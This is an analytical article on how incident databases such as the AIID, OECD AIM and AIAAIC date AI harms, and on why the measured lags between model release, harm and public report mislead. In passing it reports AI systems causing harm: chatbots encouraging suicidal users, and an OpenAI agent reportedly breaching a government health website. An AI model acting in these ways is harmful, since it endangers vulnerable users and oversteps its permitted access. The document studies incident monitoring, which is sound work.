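# Measuring the lag between AI model release and incident discovery

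## The dates between a release and a recorded incident

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm, such as a robotaxi driving into a flooded road, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, or police arresting the wrong person after a false face-recognition match. Several organisations record such events in public databases, mostly from press coverage. Researchers have used these databases to study how long after a model's release its failures are discovered.

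Knowing this lag would help anyone deciding how long to monitor a new model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after they reach the market, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act prescribes no method for analysing the results. A developer could concentrate its staff on the first six weeks if nearly all serious failures surfaced by then, but not if many took a year.

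The dates also help show whether testing could have caught a fault before release. Developers test models partly by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, but such tests cover only the failures that testers anticipate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) names three sources of failure that they can miss: emergent behaviour, adversarial attacks and unplanned uses. A fault that any user could have triggered on the first day suggests a gap in the tests. Other faults appear only in response to later events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from March 2026 in which the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly mistook a genuine graveyard photograph for a picture of some other disaster. The photograph was connected with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, less than three weeks earlier. Testers could have checked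 how well either model recognises news photographs in general, but they could not have used that photograph.

### Incidents, hazards and three databases

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm.

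The AI Incident Database uses a different threshold, counting both alleged harm and near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) illustrates near harm with a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupts just before the victim transfers the money. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the third database, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. Under that definition, a failure is not an incident until it becomes public.

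These differences matter for timing because a hazard has no start of harm to count from. The entries for 2 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a warning by Elon Musk about human extinction and one by the Greek prime minister about deepfakes in elections. Both are hazards, so neither should be included when calculating how long a model took to fail.

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors gather the articles, court filings and other documents about one event under one numbered incident. The numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and the AIID's *Large language model developers* page shows a later entry, number 1783, about a boy's death in Lebanon.

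Each day, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically takes clusters of news articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. At the start of December 2026, AIM held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, some 630 more than the OECD had displayed about three weeks earlier.

The AIAAIC Repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and grew into an open public resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. People curate it by hand, and it includes controversies as well as incidents.

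In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the three collections comparable by merging duplicate records and keeping only events in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm. For January 2016 to early September 2026, they counted 2,872 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository together, and another 6,129 from AIM. AIM's headline total is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct harms it contains.

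### Six dates

Up to six dates can fall between a model's release and its appearance in an incident database. The right-hand column below follows an invented case in which a pharmacy chain builds a dosing assistant on another company's language model.

| Date | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | The model, version or feature becomes available to the users concerned | 3 March 2025: the developer releases the model |
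| Start date | The harm begins | 14 February 2026: a customer takes a wrong dose on the assistant's advice |
| Discovery | Someone first connects the harm with the AI system | 2 April 2026: her doctor reads the chat log |
| First public report | The case becomes public | 20 May 2026: a newspaper prints the story |
| Record date | A label: the date under which the database lists the incident | Depends on the database |
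| Entry date | An editor or a program adds the incident to the database | 3 July 2026 |

Two intervals make up the time from release to first report:

**time from release to first report = release-to-harm time + reporting lag**

The release-to-harm time is the start date minus the release date, here 348 days. The reporting lag is the date of the first public report minus the start date, here 95 days. The entry lag is the entry date minus the date of the first public report, here 44 days. The first two add up to 443 days, the time from the release to the first public report, and all three add up to 487 days, the time from the release to the database entry.

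The three intervals have different causes and call for different remedies. The 348 days depend on the model and on who used it and for what. The 95 days depend on a patient, a doctor and a journalist, and the 44 days on an editor's backlog. If most of the total were reporting lag, a better channel for doctors' complaints would shorten it, but monitoring new models for longer would not. Someone who knew only the total might conclude that new models need close monitoring for that whole period.

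The reporting lag can also be split in two, at the day of discovery. In the invented case, 47 days pass before the doctor makes the connection and another 48 before the public hears of it. Real incidents usually can't be split this way because nobody records the day of discovery. With data breaches, by contrast, firms typically report when a breach began, when they discovered it and when it ended, as state-level notification laws require, according to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*. Even these discovery dates may be wrong, and the paper examines whether firms misstate them to postpone disclosure.

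The first person to notice a problem with an AI system may well work for its provider. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. These were operational faults that may not have harmed anyone, but they show that a company can know of a problem well before the press does, or without the press ever finding out. Because discovery leaves so little trace, researchers use the date of the first public report instead, so they can't separate the time between discovery and that report from the rest of the reporting lag.

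### The record date is only a label

Of the six dates, the record date is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like the date the incident happened but may not be. A database could list the pharmacy case under 14 February, when the customer took the dose, or under 20 May, when the newspaper ran the story. If she sued on 12 June and the case was added to the database from the lawsuit, the record could have that date instead.

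Real records also vary in which date they use. AIM lists New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images generated by Grok under 1 December 2026, although the state alleges that the companies had already ignored repeated warnings. It lists an OpenAI agent's June breach of an Australian health department website under 10 November 2026, when the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator was in the news. AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form has one field for the date an event did "happen/escalate", although an event can happen on one day and escalate on another. AIID editors prefer the date of the event itself and use another date when they cannot establish it. Allmendinger and colleagues had a start date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents and used the record date for the others.

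The choice of incident date changes any lag calculated from it. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page offers a chart called "Reporting Lag", defined as the gap between an incident's date and the publication of its first report. This gap is the true reporting lag if the incident date is the date the harm began. In the pharmacy case, it would be 95 days. Using the date of the newspaper story instead would give a lag of zero, regardless of when the harm began, and using the date of the lawsuit would give minus 23 days.

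Published delays differ widely, partly for this reason. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a 2026 analysis of AIID data, reports a median reporting delay of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between start date and record date among incidents for which they had both. The two figures cover different kinds of incident and different pairs of dates, so they do not contradict each other.

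The entry date at least has a clear meaning, but it mostly reflects when an editor took up a case. Incident 1476 in the AIID, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, entered the database in 2026. Atherton also describes searching back through the local press in Kosovo, after reports of AI-generated election videos there, for earlier incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. A chart of new entries by month would show a burst from Kosovo in mid-2026, though some of the videos dated from the previous year.

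### Which release?

The other end of the interval is no firmer. Suppose that the pharmacy opened its assistant to customers on 1 September 2025, six months after the developer had released the underlying model. Suppose also that the developer altered the model on 10 February 2026 without announcing it. The wrong dose followed four days later. There are now three candidates for the release date:

| Counting from | Days until harm | Days until first report |
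|---|---|---|
| The unannounced update, 10 February 2026 | 4 | 99 |
| The opening of the pharmacy's assistant, 1 September 2025 | 166 | 261 |
| The original release of the model, 3 March 2025 | 348 | 443 |

By these counts, the same failure took four days, five and a half months or almost a year to cause harm, or well over a year if the count runs from the original release to the newspaper story. All the arithmetic is correct, but the right row depends on what introduced the fault. If the update introduced it, the first row applies and the model failed almost at once. The last row applies if the fault was there from the beginning and lay dormant until someone's question triggered it.

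Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can change an AI system without notifying the companies that deploy it. A change may be large even when the product keeps its name. Mengesha and colleagues used figures published by OpenAI to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded as the company wanted in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimate about 80% for August and September 2025, after the first release of GPT-5, and about 92% from October, after an update. These numbers are rough, partly because OpenAI gave some percentages only in graphs or in relative terms. If they are roughly right, the share of undesired responses fell by more than half while the model's name stayed the same. An analyst who dated every such failure from August would treat two systems that behaved differently as one.

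New features and wider access raise the same difficulty. A company may offer a model to paying subscribers first, open it to everybody some months later, and then add memory or the ability to act on a user's accounts. Each step reaches new people or exposes existing users to something new. On 1 December 2026, AIM listed a lawsuit in which parents from eight US states object to Gemini tools in Google's educational products. For their children, the relevant release date is the day those tools reached the school's software, which may differ from the day Google launched the model.

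Products that one company builds on another's model add a further step. Allmendinger and colleagues attributed each incident to whoever provided or deployed the finished system, not to the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it. When they also counted those suppliers, their sample of incidents involving companies with US securities filings grew from 1,901 to 1,954. This small increase includes only the cases in which someone could identify the supplier.

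Many incident records don't identify a specific model, so the time since its release can't be calculated. Atherton and McGregor allow an incident into the AIID when the exact model is unknown, as long as a source establishes that AI was involved, and the field for the implicated system may say only "Chatbots". None of the incident fields they describe is for a release date. To find one, a researcher has to identify the model, determine which version was running on the day of the harm, and look up when that version became available to the people affected.

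## How incident databases date what they record

The date a database would list for the pharmacy case depends on the rules its organisation has set for its editors or software. AIID editors work down a ranked list of dates. AIM takes its dates from the news. AIAAIC entries may give only a month or a year.

### The AIID's order of preference

In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor give editors six options for an incident's date, in order of preference. Subtracting the incident's date from the date of the first public report should give the reporting lag. The right-hand column shows what this subtraction would give for each option.

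| Order | Date the editor enters | First public report minus this date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harmful event | The reporting lag |
| 2 | The first harm in an ongoing episode | The lag from the first documented harm |
| 3 | The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series | The lag for the first known act only |
| 4 | A lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation | Too short, and possibly negative |
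| 5 | The first public report of harm | Zero, whatever the true lag |
| 6 | Publication of the baseline report | Zero or negative |

The first option suits events that happen at a clear moment, such as a collision or the filing of a legal motion with invented citations. A scam may begin on the day the deceptive material reaches its target, even if money changes hands later. For a discriminatory hiring tool, editors use the earliest documented decision. The first unfair decision may have come well before that, so even the second option can understate a lag.

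The lower options cause more trouble. Suppose nobody could establish when the pharmacy's customer took the wrong dose. The fourth option outranks the fifth, so an editor building the record after she sued would enter the date of the lawsuit rather than the date of the earlier newspaper story, and the lag would be negative. The sixth option can also make the lag negative, because the baseline report (the source from which an editor first builds the record) need not be the earliest article. Atherton and McGregor prefer a clear, accessible source such as a court filing to an earlier but weaker story.

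No field in the guide shows which of the six options an editor chose. Editors who fall back on a lawsuit date should say so in a free-text note, and the guide's template for these notes has spaces for the incident date, the evidence for it and the day the record was created. But the guide describes timeline and clarification notes as "always optional", so an empty note doesn't prove that the date is the day of the harm. A researcher has to check the attached reports for evidence, such as a statement that a motion was "filed with the Court on April 9, 2026".

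Many records also predate these rules. The October 2026 edition expanded the guidance on incident dating, according to the guide's version history, and by then the AIID already had well over a thousand incidents. Atherton and McGregor apply the new edition to new and actively revised records. They leave wider cleanup to planned audits, which will check for weak incident dates among other problems. Some dates will therefore change, and two researchers who download the database a year apart may calculate different lags for the same incident.

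Some harms cannot be given a start date, however carefully an editor checks. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and equally unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident with one date, which hides when each family suffered, or record each family's case as a separate incident, which requires facts that the public record may not contain.

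### Lawsuits, campaigns and studies

The timing data also depend on what editors count as the same incident. When a lawsuit, fine or recall follows from an event already in the AIID, editors attach the new documents to the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the record of the obstruction. A class action about a continuing harm doesn't change the incident date either, if an earlier start is documented. A record can therefore hold both the original date and reports from years later, which makes long delays measurable. However, a recall notice may reveal previously unreported crashes, and these can become separate incidents.

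An editor may record a disinformation campaign as one incident, dated from its first known act, and also create a record for a single deepfake within it if the deepfake has its own date, victim or consequences. If the campaign began in January, the deepfake appeared in May and a newspaper article exposed both in June, the two records would show lags of five months and one month. A researcher who treated these lags as independent observations would count one discovery twice.

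The AIID usually doesn't count a study of many failures as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file an aggregate study as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event, when it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. They also tell editors to exclude, by default, errors that occurred only in testing. AIM has no equivalent rule for studies, and this affects its records.

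### How AIM builds a record

Since November 2024, according to the OECD, AIM's software has built each record in five steps:

1. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event. AIM retrieves the clusters tagged with AI concepts such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
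3. The models then classify every article in the cluster separately, and the cluster takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, a cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles, chosen from different outlets by the outlets' national rankings.
5. The software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM gains a new record.

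The software runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, which gives newspapers time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. The OECD gives two different estimates of how many incidents or hazards the software finds each day, around 10 and around 30. The growth in AIM's total during November 2026 fits the higher estimate.

No step in this process requires anyone to establish when the harm began. For the fourth step, the OECD lists details including the harm type, severity, country and affected groups, but not a start date. If the articles mention a start date, the summary may repeat it, but a researcher would have to read the summary to find it. Because the software writes the summary when it adds the record, a start date or model version that emerges in court a year later will be missing unless someone updates the entry.

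### Why long delays disappear

AIM collects further articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event by mistake.

In the pharmacy case, the newspaper story of 20 May would produce one record. Coverage of the lawsuit would arrive 23 days later, after the four days had ended, and Event Registry would probably group it as a new cluster. Only the fifth step could then connect the two, and it would succeed only if a summary of a lawsuit against a pharmacy chain was similar enough to a summary of one woman's overdose. If the match failed, AIM would hold two records, one from May and one from June, and neither would include 14 February, the date she took the dose. The apparent reporting lag in each would be close to zero instead of 95 days.

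Mengesha and colleagues show how often something like this happens. They searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and "composite narratives", meaning stories about a general pattern or several cases together, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The figures don't separate duplicates from composites, so the surplus can't all be attributed to the four-day window, but they do show that the merging step leaves many records unmerged.

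An analyst who treats the AIM date as the start of harm will overestimate the time from release to harm, because it will include the wait for publicity, and underestimate the reporting lag. Each later lawsuit, hearing or settlement can also appear as another failure, dated months after the event that caused it.

Researchers can merge some of the duplicate records. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which described the same incident. The model had to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but "a wrong merge erases an incident". This rule is sensible for counting incidents but less suitable for timing them, because a lawsuit that reaches the press a year after the harm could still remain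 in the data as a second, more recent incident.

### Two records dated by a publication

Some AIM records don't describe a single event. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*, an AIM entry dated 4 September 2025, covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard found that the share of leading chatbots' answers containing false information had risen from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. The attached articles appeared between 4 and 9 September 2025, so the record date is when the press coverage began, and some of the false answers were more than a year old by then.

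Subtracting a chatbot's release date from 4 September would give the time from its release to NewsGuard's publication, which has little to do with how soon the chatbot failed. The audit also covered several companies' products, so there is no single release date to subtract. If NewsGuard published such an audit every September, AIM could show a spike in chatbot failures every September that had no connection to any release.

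The "incident" label is also open to dispute. AIM's classifier classified one of the attached articles, from a newspaper in El Salvador, as a hazard because the article documented no specific case of harm. It classified the others as incidents, and AIM used the majority label. Under the AIID's rule for aggregate studies, an editor would probably have filed the same audit as an issue and left it out of the incident count.

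A second entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Influence Voters and Spread Misinformation in Elections*, is listed under 3 February 2026. Its summary refers to "studies" in which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini influenced voters in several countries, including Brazil, often with incorrect or biased information. It doesn't include the date of any answer or the version of either model. A researcher could use the articles attached to the NewsGuard record to get back to August 2024, but the summary of the election record has no similar starting point, and the failures could have happened weeks or years before February 2026.

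AIM classifies both records as incidents involving chatbots, so a search for chatbot failures would return them alongside reports of individual deaths. Anyone comparing failure dates with release dates has to remove such records or trace the original tests and correct the records' dates.

### The break in November 2024

AIM's older records came from a different method. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a classifier that examined one sentence at a time. It picked out pairs of names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and estimated whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. In validation, 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe such an incident, and it found 90% of the true cases. But the developers chose the validation sentences, and incidents are much rarer in a day's news than in that set, so false alarms probably made up a larger share of what it flagged in the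 news.

The definition changed too. The older method defined an incident or hazard as an "unexpected or unintended event" that led to harm, potential harm or deviations from expected performance. Read literally, that definition covers a system that behaves oddly without hurting anyone, but it fits poorly with a criminal's deliberate use of a deepfake. The current definition counts the deepfake as an incident once it has hurt someone, and no longer counts the odd behaviour as one.

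A jump in AIM's monthly counts around November 2024 could therefore come from the new classifier, the new definition, a real increase in failures or some mixture of these. There is little reason to attribute it to the models released that autumn until someone has ruled out the classifier and the definition.

The OECD is now re-annotating the older records with the current method. This should make the labels more consistent, but it can't recover events that the old classifier missed. While the work continues, the count for a given month in 2023 may also depend on when a researcher looked it up. The newer method has also changed over time. The OECD now uses o3-mini to write the summaries and decide on merges, but OpenAI only released that model on 31 January 2025, so the OECD must have changed at least those steps after the switch. Starting a time series in December 2024 avoids the largest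 break but leaves out the first two years after ChatGPT's launch.

### Dates known only to the month or year

AIAAIC's dates pose a simpler problem, which is that some give only a month or a year. When Allmendinger and colleagues fell back on record dates, they found 929 in this form. For 528 of these, they could substitute the date of the earliest news report cited for that period. The new dates are more precise, but they date the news reports rather than the events. Incidents dated only to the year were counted in the first quarter, and the researchers warn that this inflates their first-quarter counts.

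Placeholder dates can reverse the order of events. Suppose a company released a chatbot in March 2025, the chatbot harmed someone in October, and the database gives only "2025" as the date of the harm. If a program converts the year to 1 January, the harm appears to come two months before the release. An analyst might then delete the record as an obvious error and lose a case in which the harm took seven months to appear.

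Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered these differences in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for which they assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases. They had full dates for the AIM records but only years for the rest, and one AIAAIC record gave a range of several years, so they analysed everything by year. They state that the AIID records only a year, which is hard to reconcile with an editors' guide that asks for the date of the event. Their codebook defines the year as the one in which the incident occurred or became public, so the data mix the two dates.

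Yearly data can show that reports of harm to children increased after 2022, but not how soon after a release the harm occurred. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a ChatGPT incident dated "2023" could have happened anywhere from 32 to 396 days later. The trend is also hard to interpret. The yearly totals mostly follow press coverage, because AIM supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents (86%). The most common type of failure, using AI in ways that violated expectations about children's safety, peaked in 2024 and 2025, before and after AIM changed its method.

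### Attaching a release date

Neither the OECD's account of AIM nor the AIID guide describes a field for a model's release date. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a separate registry for failures of AI agents, summarises AIAAIC's metadata as covering risk, harm, sector, system and governance. The summary does not mention release dates, but it is too brief to rule out that AIAAIC records them.

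Model versions are hardly better documented. Editors fill in the AIID's field for implicated systems with a general class and, when they know it, a named product or model. The guide's example has "ChatGPT" as the specific entry and "Large language models" and "chatbots" as the classes. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. Older records may lack even the product, because an editor who opens one for an unrelated reason doesn't have to research the missing system.

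Compulsory reporting would not necessarily fill the gap. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between information that is unavailable to outsiders and information that is no longer available to anyone. A company may not have kept adequate logs, or the logs may have been destroyed. During a long incident, the developer may also have replaced the model several times, so the harm can't be matched to a single version.

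An analyst therefore has to work out the release date for each incident. The attached reports may give the day, the month or only the year the harm began. The model version might appear in a chat log filed in court, a company statement or a screenshot, and the developer's release notes may then show when that version was released.

Often the version will remain uncertain, and a range is then more accurate than a single number. Suppose a report attributes harm in late October 2025 to ChatGPT. The model could be, for example, GPT-5 as first released that August, its October update or, as Mengesha and colleagues note, any other model the user had chosen instead of the default. If the updated GPT-5 was responsible, the time from release to harm is a few weeks at most, or nearly three months if counted from the August release. If the user had gone back to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024,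 it is about 17 months.

A coding rule that Allmendinger and colleagues used to label harms and companies would also help with labelling model versions. Their coders had to support every label with a passage from the record or its articles, and enter "unknown" when they found none. This would prevent an analyst from assigning every unnamed chatbot to the most popular product of the month. Atherton and McGregor similarly tell AIID editors not to infer a developer from its general prevalence in the market.

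Incidents that pass the strict rule are unlikely to be typical. Cases with a documented version probably include a large share of lawsuits, in which chat logs become public, and lawsuits take time. Lags calculated from those cases alone may therefore be longer than the lags for AI incidents in general. An analyst should at least report how many incidents the rule excluded and how their reporting lags compare with those of the incidents that remained.

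The report should also give the date of the download. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two entries for the same company or product can change its incident count without any new incident. AIM has no bulk download, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assemble their copy from batches of at most 100 records.

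## Measured delays from harm to public record

In 2026, two research teams published delays calculated from these databases. The AIID's lists of new records also allow a rough estimate of how long incidents take to enter the database. The delays range from one day to well over a year.

| Data | Counted from | Counted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID, with 565 reports | Incident date | Publication of a report, apparently any report | Mean 170 days |
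| Deepfake incidents in the AIID after 2021 | Incident date | Publication of a report | Median 1 day, mean 17 days |
| Incidents in the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with a known start date | Start date | Record date | Median 117 days, middle half between 5 and 485 |
| 109 records that the AIID added from February to April 2026 | Incident date | Entry date | 45 incidents have dates in those three months, 47 have dates before 2026 |

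None of these delays is measured from a model's release. In the pharmacy case, they would cover some or all of the 139 days between the wrong dose and the database entry, but none of the 348 days before the dose. Some are means and others are medians, which explains some of the difference between them.

### Vehicle incidents: a mean of 170 days

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows its methods from disease surveillance. Health agencies estimate how long reports usually take to arrive so they can correct recent case counts for those still to come. The paper estimates this delay for AI incidents using an October 2025 copy of the AIID, with 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The mean delay was 170 days for the 75 vehicle incidents, which run from July 2014 to February 2025.

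That is surprisingly long for a category that is mostly crashes and breakdowns on public roads. Later coverage probably accounts for part of the lag. The paper defines lag as the report date minus the incident date but does not specify whether only the first report counts. Its processing steps link every report to its incident before calculating lags, so the average seems to include all 565 reports. Vehicle incidents have 7.5 reports each, compared with 4.4 for the AIID as a whole, and a well-known crash can draw coverage of investigations and trials for years.

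In the pharmacy case, the newspaper story came 95 days after the wrong dose and the lawsuit 118 days after it. If a court ruled two years after the dose, and the press reported the lawsuit and the ruling once each, the mean delay over the three reports would be 314 days, although the public had known since day 95.

For a single incident, follow-up articles can only lengthen the average delay. Across many incidents the effect is less predictable, because counting every report gives the most weight to the incidents with the most coverage. For example, a crash might make the news the same day and draw 30 articles, on average 10 days afterwards, while an obscure failure draws one article after 1,000 days. The mean time to the first report is then 500 days, but the mean over all 31 articles is 42 days. The published figures are therefore not enough to calculate the delay before the first report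 from the 170-day figure.

The AI Incident Database's "Reporting Lag" chart avoids this problem because it measures only the time from an incident to its first report, but it still depends on which incident date the editor chose.

The mix of vehicle cases also affects the measured delay. Besides crashes, the 75 incidents include one from December 2017 about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and allegations from May 2021 that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features. Unlike a crash, misleading marketing has no obvious start date. With so few incidents, a single wrong date can also have a large effect. The paper's main text dates the accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian to October 2023, but its list of the more serious cases dates it to January 2023. If the calculation used the January date, it added about nine months to the delay for every report of that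 accident.

### The records left out

Before averaging, the researchers discarded as invalid all negative lags and all lags of more than five years, typically 8–13% of records. Some surely are invalid, but a negative lag can also result from the choice of incident date. If an editor had dated the pharmacy case by the lawsuit, this rule would have removed the newspaper story, although its true lag was 95 days.

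A lag of more than five years may be a typing error, a late follow-up article or a harm that stayed hidden that long. The five-year limit removes all three, which has little effect on the median but a large effect on the mean. If five in every hundred vehicle records had lags of seven years, for example, including them would raise the mean from 170 days to about 289. The paper doesn't report how many of the discarded lags were negative and how many were too long, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

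### Why the fitted curve has a mean of 490 days

To estimate how many recent incidents had yet to be reported, the researchers fitted a log-normal curve to the delays. This assumes that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so most delays are fairly short and a few are very long. For vehicles, the bell curve is centred at μ = 2.84 and has a standard deviation of σ = 2.59. The paper gives no unit for these parameters, but they are probably based on delays in days, the unit it uses for the mean delay. If the unit were months, the median would be about 17 months, three times the reported mean.

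In days, the curve has these averages:

**median = e^μ = e^2.84 ≈ 17 days**

**mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^(2.84 + 3.35) ≈ 490 days**

The two differ so much because σ is large. Moving one standard deviation along the bell curve multiplies or divides the delay by about 13, so roughly two thirds of delays lie between 1.3 and 228 days. The rest of the curve is just as stretched:

| Share of delays | No longer than |
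|---|---|
| 25% | 3 days |
| 50% | 17 days |
| 75% | 98 days |
| 90% | 473 days |
| 95% | 1,212 days (3.3 years) |

The mean delay is 490 days, but about nine in ten delays are shorter. The roughly 3.6% of the curve that lies beyond five years accounts for about 78% of the mean.

The theoretical mean exceeds the observed 170 days largely because the curve has no upper limit, whereas the researchers had removed every delay over five years from the data. If the curve also stops at five years, its mean falls to about 110 days.

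That is now too low, so the curve doesn't describe the data very well either. It also fits poorly at the 95th percentile, which it puts at about 20 months, even after the cut at five years. According to the paper, 95% of the actual vehicle delays were no longer than about six months. The six-month figure may come from first reports and the curve from all reports, but the paper doesn't make this clear. The 17-day figure should therefore be quoted only as the median of the fitted curve.

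A single "average lag" would not be very useful even if the curve fit the data perfectly. For example, if a city waited the mean delay of 170 days after a month of robotaxi trials before treating its list of reported incidents as complete, the curve implies that it would still be missing about 19% of the reports. The city would do better to choose the share of reports it wants, such as 90%, and wait until the curve predicts that share will have arrived.

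### Deepfakes: a median of one day

The same team studied 296 deepfake incidents with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025, partly to find out when deepfake risk had shifted. For incidents after 2021, the median lag was one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents came to light within four months. Incidents from before 2019 often had lags of several years, because people discovered them only in retrospect.

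The 170-day lag for vehicles is a mean and the one-day lag for deepfakes is a median, so their ratio of 170 overstates the difference. The vehicle mean is ten times the deepfake mean, and the median of the vehicle curve is about 17 times the deepfake median. The vehicle figure also goes back to 2014, while the deepfake figure leaves out the early years, which had the longest lags. Deepfake incidents also have only 3.8 reports each, so less follow-up coverage lengthens their average.

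Some of the difference is probably real. A fake advertisement or a fake video of a politician does harm by reaching the public, and fact-checkers look for such material. Other harms build up in private. In one case in Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026, a ChatGPT user reportedly grew emotionally dependent on an "AI boyfriend" after spending more than 20 hours a week with it. That harm has no clear start date, and outsiders could not have seen it begin.

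Incident dates can also make the lag for deepfakes look shorter than it is. Incident 1419 concerns deepfake images of the Irish television presenter Gráinne Seoige, which reportedly circulated during the 2024 general election campaign. Its AIID date is 16 February 2025, at least six weeks after the campaign. An article published that day would have a measured lag of zero. Nobody has published a count of how many deepfake records have dates later than the harm, so it is hard to say how much they lower the median.

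The one-day median also covers only the deepfakes that were in the AIID by October 2025. In early 2026, Atherton added eight Croatian and Bulgarian cases dated 2023 and 2024, most of them fake advertisements for medical products. The local press or fact-checkers may have reported these promptly, in which case they would hardly change the median. But any copy of the database is most likely to be missing the cases that nobody reported for a long time.

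### Record dates: a median of 117 days

Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find when each harm started, rather than taking the date from the databases. The model read each incident's records and linked articles and picked out the earliest date given for the harm itself. For the 4,276 incidents with a start date, the median gap between that date and the record date was 117 days. A quarter of the gaps were 5 days or less, and a quarter were 485 days or more.

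The gap is an imperfect measure of reporting lag, because a record's date is not always its publication date. If an AIID editor entered the day of the harm, the gap is zero, even if the press took a year to find out. A gap of several months in an AIID record means the editor entered a later date than the one the model found. The 117-day figure therefore combines delays in publicity with disagreements about dates, and the paper does not give separate figures for each database.

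Imprecise dates can make the measured gap too long or too short. The researchers dated a harm known only to have begun in "2024" to 1 January 2024, which can add up to a year to the gap. When an article said only that a harm had been going on "since at least" some month, the model recorded that month. The harm may have begun much earlier, so this can make the gap too short. The paper reports how well its coders agreed on the kind of harm, the victims and the companies involved, but gives no separate figure for start dates.

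More than half of the incidents have no start date at all, and they are unlikely to resemble the others. Among the paper's worked examples, an accident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent has one, as does the hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Three others have only a record date:

- emotion-recognition software that judged black faces more negatively than white ones
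- speech-recognition systems that made more errors with black speakers
- Meta's continued collection of data about users under 18

Researchers or campaigners exposed these three, and the systems had presumably been treating people this way for some time. If the incidents without a start date are generally slow, continuing harms like these, the median for all incidents could be well above 117 days. The 117-day figure could also be too high, because an article about a long-hidden harm often includes when it began, while a brief item about a scam may not.

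The delay is long enough to change what a study finds about an individual incident. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before it caused harm. When they used record dates for every incident, 106 of the 1,036 incidents with start dates in this part of the study (about a tenth) switched from "not previously disclosed" to "previously disclosed", because the company had added its warning after the harm began but before the record date. The overall pattern hardly changed. The share of incidents whose risk type the companies never disclosed, before or after, fell from 50% to 47%.

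### From incident to database entry

No published study measures entry lag on its own, but Atherton's roundups list every new AIID record with its incident date. The 109 records from February to April 2026 break down as follows:

| Incident date | Records |
|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | 45 |
| January 2026 | 17 |
| 2025 | 33 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2017 to 2023 | 4 |

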